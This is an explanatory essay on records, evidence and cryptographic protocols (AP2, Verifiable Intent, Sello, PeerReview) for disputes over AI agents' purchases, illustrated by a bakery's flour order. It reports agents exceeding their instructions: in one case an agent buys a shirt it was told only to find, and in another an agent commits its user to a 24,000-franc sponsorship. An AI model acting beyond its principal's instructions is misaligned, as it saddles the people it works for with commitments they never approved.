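Criminal procedure rules wouldn't apply to a dispute over flour, but Lord Arbuthnot also asked the minister to follow up with the civil rules. Parallel Parliament reports that, in the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bakery would face this difficulty if the marketplace's page showed an order for 4,000 kg.

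Access also becomes harder with time. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when he first raised errors in it, the Post Office said it had no information on the system, so campaigners and former users had to piece the details together. If a platform keeps its order records but discards the old software and error reports, its customers can't test the figures in those records.

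### An exchange that reversed its customers' trades

The Horizon dispute was about whether the record was right, but both sides in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, agreed on what had happened and disputed whether the platform could undo it.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017, its trading program stopped placing new orders because of an oversight by Quoine during changes to its systems, and the exchange ran short of offers. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when there were too few offers to calculate a price. Quoine's platform then automatically closed out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money and bought ether from B2C2 on their behalf at roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2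 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. No human at either company took part in the trades.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a newer document on its website that let it cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the trial judge held that this document had not become part of the contract.

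Quoine also argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known the price was a mistake. The majority of the Court of Appeal judged B2C2's knowledge by the state of mind of the programmer who had written its trading software. He had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback and was not trying to exploit anyone's error, so the majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Lord Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised a fundamental error, and that B2C2 shouldn't avoid this conclusion by leaving the trading to a computer.

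The dissent looks stronger for AI agents than it did for B2C2's software. That program followed fixed rules, so the court could ask why someone had chosen them. Nobody chose the mill's price of €0.80 in the same way, and the programmer's intentions may not help a court decide whether the mill's agent knew that a buyer had made a mistake.

In the B2C2 case, Quoine's control over its database did not give it a right to cancel the trades. If the flour marketplace cancels the bakery's order and refunds the €320, the page will accurately show "cancelled". The mill may still owe 400 kg of flour, and the marketplace may owe damages if its terms didn't allow the cancellation. But the bakery would need evidence of the original order, as B2C2 had for its trades.

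### The customer who kept a screenshot

The passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had to rely on his own screenshot, although the airline ran the chatbot and was best placed to keep a full log of the conversation. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and argued, in effect, that it was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 in total, including interest and fees.

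A screenshot is weak evidence by itself, since anyone with basic image-editing software can change the words. Here the airline had already admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", so the two sides did not have to argue about whether the screenshot was genuine. If the airline had denied the conversation, the passenger would have had a harder case. The tribunal might then have asked why the airline hadn't produced its own log, but by then the log might no longer have existed.

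A bakery that leaves everything to its agent may not even have a screenshot. The passenger read the answer himself and thought to keep it, but no one sees the mill's offer on a screen unless someone has told the agent to save it.

### "Save for manifest error"

Platforms can try to settle such arguments in advance with a clause like "our records are conclusive evidence of all transactions, save for manifest error". Banks have long used similar wording for the amount a borrower owes. Without it, a bank might have to prove every charge and interest calculation before it could collect a debt.

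English courts generally enforce these clauses between businesses and read the exception for manifest errors narrowly. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the Court of Appeal described manifest errors as blunders so obvious that they allow no difference of opinion. Under *Van der Merwe v IIG Capital* (2008), the exception also covers errors that are easy to demonstrate without extensive investigation.

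Suppose the marketplace's page shows 4,000 kg at €0.80 per kg and a total of €320. The error is manifest because 4,000 kg at that price should cost €3,200. Now suppose the page shows 400 kg, €320 and delivery on Monday, but the mill promised Friday. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so the bakery would need the original messages to prove the mistake. Depending on how much investigation that took, a court might hold that the clause prevented the bakery from making the argument. Most of Horizon's false shortfalls also looked like ordinary figures, and experts needed years to find the causes.

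The clause can be less final than it sounds. In *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings v Blacks Outdoor Retail* (2023), a shop's landlord certified service charges of more than £400,000, and the lease made its certificate conclusive unless there was manifest or mathematical error or fraud. The tenant objected that much of the work was unnecessary. The UK Supreme Court held that the tenant had to pay first but could sue afterwards to recover the money. The majority was reluctant to let the landlord be the final judge of its own claim. A court could read a marketplace's clause the same way, depending on the wording of the rest of the contract. The bakery could manage to pay a disputed €320 before suing, but having to pay €320,000 first could ruin it.

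Courts also insist on clear wording. In *Tai Hing Cotton Mill v Liu Chong Hing Bank* (1985), an employee of a Hong Kong textile company had forged about 300 cheques. The bank's terms treated monthly statements as correct if the customer didn't object in time. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court, found the terms too vague to make the company bear the loss. To get that result, the bank had to make the consequences clear to the customer. It is hard to see how a marketplace could do that when an agent accepts long terms with no person reading them.

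Legislation adds further limits. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 treats a term that restricts the rules of evidence as a kind of exclusion clause, so in standard terms it may have to pass a test of reasonableness. UK and EU consumer law list terms that unduly restrict the available evidence as potentially unfair. The bakery, as a business, would have to rely on the weaker protection of the 1977 Act.

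### Which remedies would have worked?

Exporting data is the easiest protection, but it has to happen during the deal. An export made after the marketplace has changed the order page contains the changed version. The bakery's agent should therefore save the offer, the order and every later change as it receives them. If the mill's agent does the same and the copies match, the marketplace will struggle to defend a page that differs from both.

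The bakery could have edited its own copy. Many automatic notices from platforms carry a security code, but a code like Stripe's doesn't solve this problem. Stripe computes the code with a secret that it shares with the recipient. The recipient can therefore check that the notice came from Stripe, but can't prove this to an arbitrator, because the recipient could have made the same code. A digital signature would prove it, since only Stripe would hold the signing key.

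Keeping copies of hashes with an outside party, the anchoring described earlier, would expose later changes. If Fujitsu had given an independent body a hash of each branch's accounts every evening, the next comparison would have revealed an unexplained remote change to an earlier day. The hashes would not have helped at Dalmellington, because the system recorded the false £24,000 from the start.

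Somebody has to examine the system to find bugs of that kind. Many technology companies pay for a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm tests their controls, often over several months. The report can show that few employees are able to edit orders, but it doesn't certify any particular order. In 2011 the Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, raised concerns about control over privileged access to Horizon. In 2013 the forensic accountants Second Sight reported two defects that had affected 76 branches, and in 2015 the Post Office ended their engagement. An audit is of limited use to customers if the audited company can dismiss the auditor and keep the details to itself.

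A legal duty to preserve evidence can override the 30-day limits. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright cases. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, so it considerably reduced the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuits. It didn't apply to business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

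No court will issue such an order for €320 of flour before the records expire. The bakery could instead ask for a clause in its contracts with the software firm and the marketplace requiring them to preserve all records of an order for a year after receiving written notice. The software firm would also have to save the AI provider's responses, since the bakery has no contract with the provider. The notice has to go out before the shortest deletion period ends. The bakery's accounting program could send it automatically whenever the order, the payment and the weight of flour on the delivery note don't match.

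## What is gained when each side signs what it saw?

Relying on a platform's record is risky because one organisation can change it alone. Medieval creditors and debtors avoided this problem with tally sticks. They cut notches across a stick to show the amount owed, split it lengthwise through the notches, and each kept a piece. If the creditor later cut an extra notch, the pieces no longer matched. The English Exchequer, which collected the king's revenue, used tallies until 1826.

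Scribes did something similar with written contracts. They wrote the terms out twice on one sheet of parchment, wrote a word such as "chirographum" between the copies and cut through the word, often along a wavy line, so that only the true counterpart fitted. From 1195 English royal courts had some land agreements written out three times and kept the third copy, which helped if one side lost or altered its copy.

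Digital signatures can also keep one side from altering the record. If the bakery holds an offer signed by the mill, and the mill holds an acceptance signed by the bakery, neither can change the price alone, because it would need the other's secret key. They could still change it together, which might matter to a tax inspector but not in a dispute between them.

### Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give agents' purchases signed records of this kind. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

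| Role | What it does | In the flour deal |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, assembles the order and carries out the purchase | The bakery's agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is about to authorise and obtains her consent | An approval screen on the baker's phone |
| Merchant | Fixes the goods and the price, and checks that the agent may buy them | The mill |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment after checking that the agent may use it | The bakery's bank or digital wallet |
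| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment and checks that it belongs to this order | The payment service |

AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check on a mandate has to run in ordinary, predictable code, even if the merchant or the bank uses AI for other work. AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains that agents are unpredictable, so even a well-behaved one needs tighter limits than a human user.

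One organisation can play several roles, which weakens the evidence. If the software firm runs the bakery's agent, shows the approval screen in its own app and supplies the means of payment, the bakery's side of the record again comes from a single firm. If the marketplace signs orders on the mill's behalf, the bakery has the marketplace's signature and must show separately that this signature binds the mill.

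### Five documents tied together by hashes

When the baker is present to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The bakery's agent assembles the order with the mill, and the mill signs it. This signed order is the checkout.
2. The agent drafts two mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain the hash of the checkout.
3. The trusted surface displays them. The baker approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
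4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The mill compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, then starts the payment.
6. The payment service checks that the payment mandate matches the order, takes the money and signs a payment receipt. The mill signs a checkout receipt.

Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. Applying the toy hash function from the earlier examples to the sum of the figures in each document shows how the documents depend on each other.

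| Document | Signed by | Figures in it | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Mill | 400 kg, €320 | 2 |
| Checkout mandate | Baker | The whole checkout (400 and 320) and its hash, 2 | 42 |
| Payment mandate | Baker | €320 and the checkout's hash, 2 | 36 |
| Checkout receipt | Mill | Order accepted; answers mandate 42 | |
| Payment receipt | Payment service | Payment made; answers mandate 36 | |

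Suppose flour prices rise and the mill claims that the order was for €360. It can sign a new checkout with its own key, but the new checkout's hash is 31. Both of the baker's mandates contain the original hash, 2, and the mill can't sign new mandates for her. An operator can rewrite its own hash chain alone, but the bakery, the mill and the payment service would all have to take part in forging this record.

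The links also keep the details of the order private from the bank. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the mandate identifies the order only by its hash, so the bank learns that the mill is to receive €320 but not what for. To stop the bank from guessing a short order from its hash, AP2 requires the merchant to use a type of signature that includes fresh randomness, which works like a salt.

### Purchases within limits approved in advance

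A baker who must approve every order on her phone gains little from having an agent. According to the AP2 specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the protocol when the user sees and approves the final order. AP2's mandates matter more when the baker is asleep or busy, a situation the specification calls "human not present".

In that case the baker signs "open" mandates, which contain her agent's public key and limits instead of a particular order. The agent later finds an order within those limits, signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key, and presents both pairs. The mill and the bank check that the baker's limits cover the purchase. They see only the parts of the open mandates that they need, so a mill on a list of three approved suppliers doesn't learn who the other two are.

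AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes an agent buying a pair of limited-edition trainers. The user allows one pair in a women's size 9 from one shop, and the matching payment mandate sets a limit of $200. Both permissions expire after an hour. The agent signs for a $199 pair 19 seconds after the user approves, and the checkout and payment mandates contain the same hash of the shop's order.

The standard limits suit buying trainers better than ordering flour. The baker can specify approved sellers, particular products in exact quantities, a total price range and a payment period. A ceiling of €320 on exactly 400 kg works as a limit of €0.80 per kg. But none of the standard limits covers the delivery date, so the agent could accept delivery the following Tuesday and still pass every check. The Friday deadline would have to be in the mill's signed order, and the agent would have to notice if it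 was missing. The baker also can't let the agent decide how much flour to buy from its own forecast, because the quantity in the order has to match the mandate exactly. Developers may define new types of limit if they also specify how to check them.

Repeat purchases are harder to check. The baker could sign a mandate for one order a month with a total budget of €4,000, but whoever checks the next order needs to know how much the agent has already spent. The specification forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until the previous attempt has been rejected, unless the mandate allows repeats. Because this rule relies on the agent, the party most likely to malfunction, the bank also has to keep count. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a proposal by EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, for a shared service that could track whether a mandate is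 still active and how it has been used.

A larger weakness is that the user's signature may not come from the user. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a "trusted agent provider" model, in which the provider's key replaces the user's. The key in the trainers example is labelled "agent-provider-key-1". If the bakery bought flour this way, the software firm would sign for the baker. A dishonest firm could sign a mandate she never saw, and it would pass all the mill's checks. The mill would have good evidence against the software firm, but the bakery would have no better evidence than before.

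### The checks in a dispute

If the bakery and the mill later disagree, AP2 requires whoever examines the evidence to make these checks:

1. Verify the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done at the time, including the signatures and any limits.
2. Recompute the hash of the checkout instead of relying on the hash stored with it.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
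4. Verify the payment mandate, using the checkout hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate.

If all five checks succeed, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. In the flour deal, they would rule out an altered price and a payment that belonged to another order. An arbitrator could run the checks on copies from either side, because the signatures don't depend on where the copies came from.

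However, the documents don't cover anything after the payment. A checkout receipt confirms that the mill accepted the order, not that 400 kg of flour arrived, and the protocol doesn't include Monday's forecast. The mill could also take the signed mandate and never return its receipt.

AP2 leaves out most of what happens after the checks. It doesn't decide who bears a loss or whether the bakery can get its money back through a chargeback, and it sets no period for keeping the documents. The agent or the mill may be able to supply the checkout mandate, and the agent, the bank, the card network or the payment service may have the payment mandate, but the specification doesn't require any of them to hand anything over. The specification describes an automated way to fetch the checkout mandate, using the hash in the payment mandate to find it, as very useful but leaves it for a later version.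 If the mill and the software firm both delete their copies after a month, the bank can still prove that the baker authorised €320 for an order whose hash was 2, but nobody can prove what the order was.

Version 0.2 also doesn't cover one agent passing its authority to another. A bakery agent that hires a specialist purchasing agent would have to work out for itself how to pass on the baker's limits.

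### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification for the same problem. It builds the evidence in three layers:

1. A credential provider, such as a bank, signs a statement that links the user's identity and card to a key on her device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user signs with that key. She either confirms a final order, in which case her approval lasts about 15 minutes, or sets limits for her agent, which last from 24 hours to 30 days.
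3. If she has set limits, the agent signs the purchase in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant. Both parts contain the same hash of the order and last about five minutes.

The baker might use the second option to ask for flour from one of three mills for under €350. Its design is very close to AP2's but differs in details that matter in a dispute.

| | AP2 v0.2 | Verifiable Intent v0.1 |
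|---|---|---|
| Whose key signs the user's limits | The user's, or a trusted agent provider's | The user's device |
| How long the limits last | As short a time as the task allows | 24 hours to 30 days |
| What joins the order to the payment | A hash of the order the merchant signed | The same |
| Limits on the product | Listed products in exact quantities | Allowed items; name, brand, colour and size are for information only |
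| Deciding disputes | Checks on the evidence, but no procedure | Out of scope |

The device key helps the bakery because the software firm can't sign in the baker's place. The treatment of product descriptions is more worrying, because software can reject an order that costs too much or pays the wrong mill, but nothing forces it to reject cake flour when the description is for bread flour. The baker would discover the mistake when the dough failed to rise, and could then show that the delivered sacks didn't match the signed description.

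The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords, describes Verifiable Intent as a framework from Mastercard and Google. The Alliance says the record combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions she gave her agent and the resulting transaction. But according to Mastercard, what the consumer signs is a set of limits on amounts, items and merchants. These limits may differ from what she told the agent.

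### An agent told to find a shirt but not buy it

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invented case. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

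The retailer may not have been careless. Many websites let a user give an application standing access to her account, and she may have granted it weeks before. The application presents a valid access token, so the retailer sees that it has permission to buy. The retailer never receives the instruction not to buy this particular shirt, which stays with the AI company.

The law can make this gap expensive. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that in the US, a consumer who gives an agent credentials to make payments is presumed to have authorised what it does with them, even when that goes beyond what she intended.

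Mandates for specific tasks solve much of the problem. Under AP2, a merchant must receive a checkout mandate before completing a sale. A user who wants only a search signs no mandate, so a participating retailer should refuse any order the agent places. Stuff goes further by proposing a separate reference number for every task. The AI company would sign a statement tying the number to the user's account, the agent and the approved limits, and the retailer and payment service would keep the number with their own records. An investigator could then match all the records of one task without relying on names or times. Each number would need to be short-lived so that companies couldn't use it to track a customer across shops.

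AP2's hashes link the order to the payment and both to the user's limits, but they don't identify the conversation in which the user set the task. This matters when an older mandate is still valid. Suppose the baker signs a monthly mandate for 400 kg of flour, and on Monday tells her agent only to collect quotes because she may close for a week. The agent misunderstands and buys the flour under the monthly mandate. The purchase passes the mill's checks and all five checks in the dispute. AP2 leaves the choice of mandate to the agent. The baker could reduce the risk by signing mandates that expire sooner, but then she would have to approve more of them.

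Errors in translating her words into limits are harder to fix. The agent itself works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't cover how it does this. For example, if the baker asks for 400 kg at no more than 80 cents a kilo, the agent might set the ceiling at €400 instead of €320. Even AP2's documentation gets an amount wrong. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50, while the full mandate on the same page correctly uses 20,000 for $200. If the bakery's software and the bank's use different units for this field, the limit will be wrong by a factor of 100.

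As a safeguard, the agent must repeat the task back and the user must approve it before leaving. This will catch some errors, especially large ones. But a baker who approves ten mandates a week will probably stop reading them closely, and her signature then makes her position worse, because the mill can show that she agreed to pay up to €400. Lee Castleton had a similar problem after signing Horizon's accounts, although he had no way to dispute the figures, while the baker could have refused.

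Stuff recommends that the AI company keep both the original request and the approved limits, so that investigators can compare them. That is sensible, but the request would then have all the weaknesses of a record in an operator's log. It would be better to put a salted hash of the request in the mandate and give the baker the request and the salt. The software firm couldn't later rewrite "no more than 80 cents" without contradicting the mandate, which the mill and the bank also hold. An arbitrator would still have to decide what an ambiguous request meant.

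Mandates also don't stop agents from making promises in ordinary messages. The Star's *AI agents* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup founder named Heyneman, who asked his agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and, against his instructions, agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay. A mandate with a low spending limit could have blocked the payment, but the agent had made the promise before any checkout. The businessman would have needed to know to ask for a mandate before relying on the agent's word.

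Lawmakers and standards bodies have covered only part of this so far. According to Stuff, the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. The bill doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies. NIST is working on how agents can prove their authority, but its February draft excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. To the bakery, the mill's agent would be one of those.

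### Sello: a receipt from the service that the agent called

Under AP2, both receipts go to the shopping agent, and the payment receipt also goes to the credential provider and sometimes to the card network. The bakery gets copies only if the software firm's agent passes them on or its bank supplies one. Figuera designed Sello to remove this dependence. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, and the agent's owner can collect it without asking the operator. He compares the service to the named witnesses who put their seals on Mesopotamian clay contracts around 3000 BCE.

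If the payment service used by the bakery adopted Sello, a payment would go as follows:

1. The agent has an authorisation token that contains the bakery's public encryption key. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only the bakery can read it. The token's issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The agent sends the token with its payment request. The service checks the token and either makes the payment or refuses.
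3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the bakery, signs the encrypted version with its own key and sends it to a public transparency log.
5. The bakery hashes its copy of the token, searches the log for that hash, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The software firm has neither the payment service's signing key nor the bakery's decryption key, so it can't forge or read a receipt. This protection depends on who issues the token, though. If the software firm issues it, it could put in its own encryption key, and the bakery couldn't read the receipts.

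Sello also covers requests that don't involve payment. The marketplace could issue a receipt for every message it accepted from the mill's agent, including the offer. But a standard receipt contains only a hash of the message, so the bakery needs an exact copy from somewhere else to prove the price. The payment receipt might show that a request succeeded at 10:04 on Monday but not that it was for €320, though services may add such details in an optional field.

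Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the size of the request, and 282 of those bytes hold the encrypted contents. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts on a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. At that speed, a service handling 1,000 requests a second would use a little under half of one processor core to create receipts. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures leave out the time needed to reach a real log.

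He suggests that services send receipts to the log in the background, after answering the agent. This avoids delays, but the €320 may leave the bakery's account before any receipt exists. If the service crashed or backed out at that point, there would be no evidence in the log.

### Collusion, unseen actions and adoption

A service can also sign a false receipt. If the mill conspired with the software firm, it could issue a receipt for an order that the bakery's agent never placed. Figuera relies on receipts from other services to expose this, since a real purchase should also produce receipts from the marketplace and the payment service. The bakery would have good reason to doubt an order that only the mill had recorded. Comparing receipts would also help if the mill issued two with different times for one order, because the payment service would have recorded only one payment. If every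 service involved takes part in the fraud, the bakery can't detect it this way.

Actions that involve no participating service leave no receipts. The bakery's agent could order flour by email from a mill that doesn't use Sello, and the log would look the same as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera tentatively proposes that certain services publish receipts at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would be suspicious. He acknowledges that an operator could block these too, and he has not built this part. The log may also return only some of the receipts, as any transparency log can. And if the bakery loses its decryption key, it can never read its old receipts again, which is a serious risk for a small firm with no IT staff.

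Sello's contribution is to combine the called service's signature with encryption for the owner and a public log. Figuera's comparison with seven other systems presents Sello as the only one in which the called service signs, but his own description of one of them, Signet, weakens that claim. Since Signet's version 0.4, the server that an agent calls has held its own key and signed its responses.

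No service was issuing Sello receipts when the paper appeared in May 2026, and Figuera admits that none had a reason to. A receipt mainly helps the customer, who could use it to win a case against the service that signed it. He hopes that regulators will require receipts, that customers will pay more for services that provide them, or that payment systems will settle only with those services. Enforcement by payment systems seems the most realistic, because merchants that use AP2 already have to return a signed receipt to the agent. A card network could also require them to encrypt a copy for the buyer and publish it.

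## What should happen when the records disagree?

Even if every party signs what it saw, the signed copies may not match. Suppose the bakery's log has 400 kg of flour at €0.80 per kg, the mill's log has it at €0.88, and the payment service has taken €352 from the bakery instead of €320. The charge matches the mill's price, but an overcharge would look the same, so the parties first need to work out what kind of disagreement they have.

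### Five kinds of disagreement

| Disagreement | In the flour deal | What can settle it | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side has no record | The mill has no trace of the bakery's acceptance | A receipt that the mill signed, or the marketplace's copy | Whether the network lost the message or the mill deleted it |
| The contents differ | €0.80 in one log, €0.88 in the other | The other side's signature on one version | Which log is wrong, if nobody signed either version |
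| The order or time differs | The mill dates its withdrawal before the acceptance | Outside timestamps, or one system that received both messages | The order of two messages sent within the clocks' margin of error |
| One party signed two versions | The mill's signature is on both prices | Version numbers, and the version that the bakery accepted | Whether the mill or a thief used the key |
| Both read the same text differently | The mill thinks "by Friday" means leaving the mill by Friday | Definitions agreed beforehand | What the words mean, if there are no definitions |

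Software can find the first four by comparing records, but it can't find a difference in interpretation that way, because both sides hold identical text with identical hashes. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study of shared records for businesses' agents, suggest that trading partners agree in advance on a profile for their line of business that defines units, rounding, conditional charges and when a deal becomes binding. That prevents many arguments, but somebody still has to interpret whatever the profile leaves out.

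Late delivery of data is also hard to prove. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that only the recipient knows when an item arrived. If the bakery claims that Monday's forecast arrived on Wednesday, the software firm can prove when it sent the forecast, but it can't prove when the forecast arrived unless the bakery signed a receipt.

### Why one side can always end up without a record

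Suppose the bakery and the mill want to exchange signatures on a contract so that either both get the other's signature or neither does. Computer scientists call this fair exchange. If the mill signs first, the bakery can hold the mill's signature for a day and see whether flour gets cheaper before returning its own. Requiring a receipt for each signature doesn't help, because there is always a last message, even if it is only a receipt, and the side that should send it can withhold it.

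Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other can't avoid this by themselves. Pagnia and colleagues give the argument as a proof by contradiction, which goes as follows for the flour deal:

1. Assume that some procedure guarantees a fair exchange without outside help. It has to end, so there is a round, n, in which the bakery first has enough information to produce the mill's signature. After round n − 1 it did not.
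2. The mill doesn't trust the bakery, so it takes part in round n only if it already has the bakery's signature. It must have obtained that in some earlier round.
3. After that earlier round, the mill had the bakery's signature and the bakery didn't have the mill's. The mill could have stopped there, so the procedure was not fair after all.

According to *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985), the proof covers only procedures in which a single message makes the whole signature computable and the recipient can't compute even one bit of it before then. The paper's own protocol avoids this by having the parties take turns releasing secrets one bit at a time. If the mill stops after receiving a bit and before sending one, the bakery has one more bit to guess than the mill, so it needs about twice as much computing as the mill to finish.

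This works only if both sides have similarly fast computers. Suppose the bakery can test a billion possibilities a second and the mill a trillion. If the mill stopped when it had 50 bits left to guess and the bakery had 51, the mill would need at most 19 minutes to finish, but the bakery would need up to 26 days. Few small businesses would want to rely on a contract that they might have to finish by guessing.

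A missing record is weak evidence of fraud. The mill may have no record of the acceptance because it deleted the message, because the message never arrived, or because the bakery's agent never sent it. Pagnia and colleagues explain that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, an honest party can't tell a slow network from a counterparty that has stopped sending them.

### A third party that acts only when something goes wrong

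The simplest remedy is an intermediary that collects, checks and forwards both signatures. A marketplace that already relays every message can do this at little extra cost. Firms that deal directly would have to pay an outsider to handle every contract, including the great majority that go smoothly.

"Optimistic" protocols need the outsider only when a party cheats or its computer crashes. The one that Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, developed relies on a kind of encryption that lets the recipient check what is inside without opening it. In outline, the exchange works like this:

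1. The bakery encrypts its signature so that only the third party can open it. It sends this to the mill with a proof that the contents are a valid signature.
2. The mill checks the proof and sends its own encrypted signature and proof.
3. The bakery sends its ordinary signature.
4. The mill sends its ordinary signature.

If the mill skips the fourth step, the bakery takes the mill's encrypted signature to the third party, which opens it. If the mill never answers the first message, the bakery can ask the third party to cancel the exchange. The third party will then refuse to open either signature. If the mill has already asked the third party to open the bakery's signature, the bakery can no longer cancel, and each side gets the other's signature.

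Asokan and colleagues consider this ability to force an end especially important because earlier optimistic protocols relied on deadlines. A long deadline leaves one side waiting to learn whether it has a deal, while a short one can expose the other side to cheating.

This design still isn't perfectly even-handed. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a party that prefers to wait before calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. For a while, the opponent can choose whether the contract is completed or lapses. In a flour deal, that choice may be worth a few euros, but agents trading assets whose prices change every second could exploit it systematically.

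Even and colleagues also describe a much simpler arrangement, a "cancellation center". A signed contract becomes binding only if neither party cancels it there within a fixed period. If the mill signs first and hears nothing, it sends a cancellation. The marketplace could offer this through an ordinary web page, without special encryption.

A third party can reconstruct a signature, but it can't produce 400 kg of flour. For exchanges like this, Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the side whose item can be taken back send it first. The bakery should therefore pay first, using a method an outsider can reverse, such as a card. Most such payments can be reversed only for a limited time, so the bakery has to notice a missing delivery before that time runs out.

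### Turning conflicting signatures into proof

A party that signs two incompatible records gives its counterparties much better evidence than one that stays silent. PeerReview, a system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, uses this to catch misbehaving computers in networks that span several organisations. Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. The hash of entry k is

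hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where s is the entry's sequence number, t its type and c its contents. Before the mill sends an offer, it has to log it. It attaches a signed statement of the entry's number and hash to the message. The bakery checks the statement, logs the offer and returns a signed statement about its own entry. Each side now has evidence that the other logged the message.

Suppose the offer is entry 12 in the mill's log and the previous hash is 10. With the toy function from the earlier hash chain, a price of 80 cents gives a hash of 42. After the dispute begins, the mill shows an arbitrator a log in which entry 12 has a price of 88 cents, and signs the entry's hash, 45. The bakery produces the mill's earlier signed statement that entry 12 had a hash of 42. A single unaltered log can't contain both hashes for entry 12, so the two signed statements prove that someone with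 the mill's key kept two versions. The arbitrator can check this without trusting the bakery.

Two signed prices don't always prove misconduct, though. If the €0.80 offer is entry 12 and the €0.88 offer is entry 13, the mill may have revised its price.

A party might also keep separate logs for different customers. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with ten units of storage that grants five to one client and eight to another. Each client sees a normal message. A mill with 500 kg of flour could do the same by promising 400 kg to a bakery and 300 kg to a café. PeerReview assigns witnesses to each computer, and everyone who receives its signed statements forwards them to the witnesses, who then request the log entries that connect the statements. If the mill has kept two logs, it can't produce one chain that fits both, and if it hands over a single complete log, the witnesses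 can see that it promised more flour than it had.

The system classifies a computer as "exposed" when there is proof against it and as "suspected" when it has failed to answer. A suspected computer can clear itself by answering. The distinction also makes sense for commercial disputes, because a mill whose server is down for an afternoon shouldn't be treated like one that signed two conflicting histories.

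Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee only that PeerReview will detect misconduct that affects an honest participant. If the mill and the software firm collude and change nothing that anyone else receives, the other participants' records will contain no trace of their messages. PeerReview also can't check facts from outside the network, such as a weather station's report of the wind.

Another limitation matters more for AI agents than for the systems the researchers tested. Witnesses check a computer's behaviour by rerunning its inputs through a reference copy of its software and comparing the outputs, which works only if the software always gives the same output for the same inputs. Many AI agents don't, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Witnesses could still detect a rewritten or forked log, but a different answer on the second run wouldn't prove that the agent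 had misbehaved.

The number of witnesses each firm needs depends heavily on how much certainty the participants want. In a network of 1,000 firms of which at most 10% are dishonest, guaranteeing every firm at least one honest witness takes 100 witnesses each. By the researchers' formula, nine each are enough if the participants accept a one-in-a-million chance that some firm has only dishonest witnesses.

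### Do three matching records outweigh two?

In the flour dispute, the mill's log, the marketplace's order page and the payment service's ledger all fit a price of €0.88. The bakery's and the software firm's records show €0.80. A simple vote among the five records would favour the mill by three to two.

But suppose the marketplace copied the price from the mill's catalogue, and the payment service charged whatever amount the marketplace sent it. A single error in the catalogue would then appear in all three records. The bakery also got its figure from the software firm, so each side of the vote has only one independent source.

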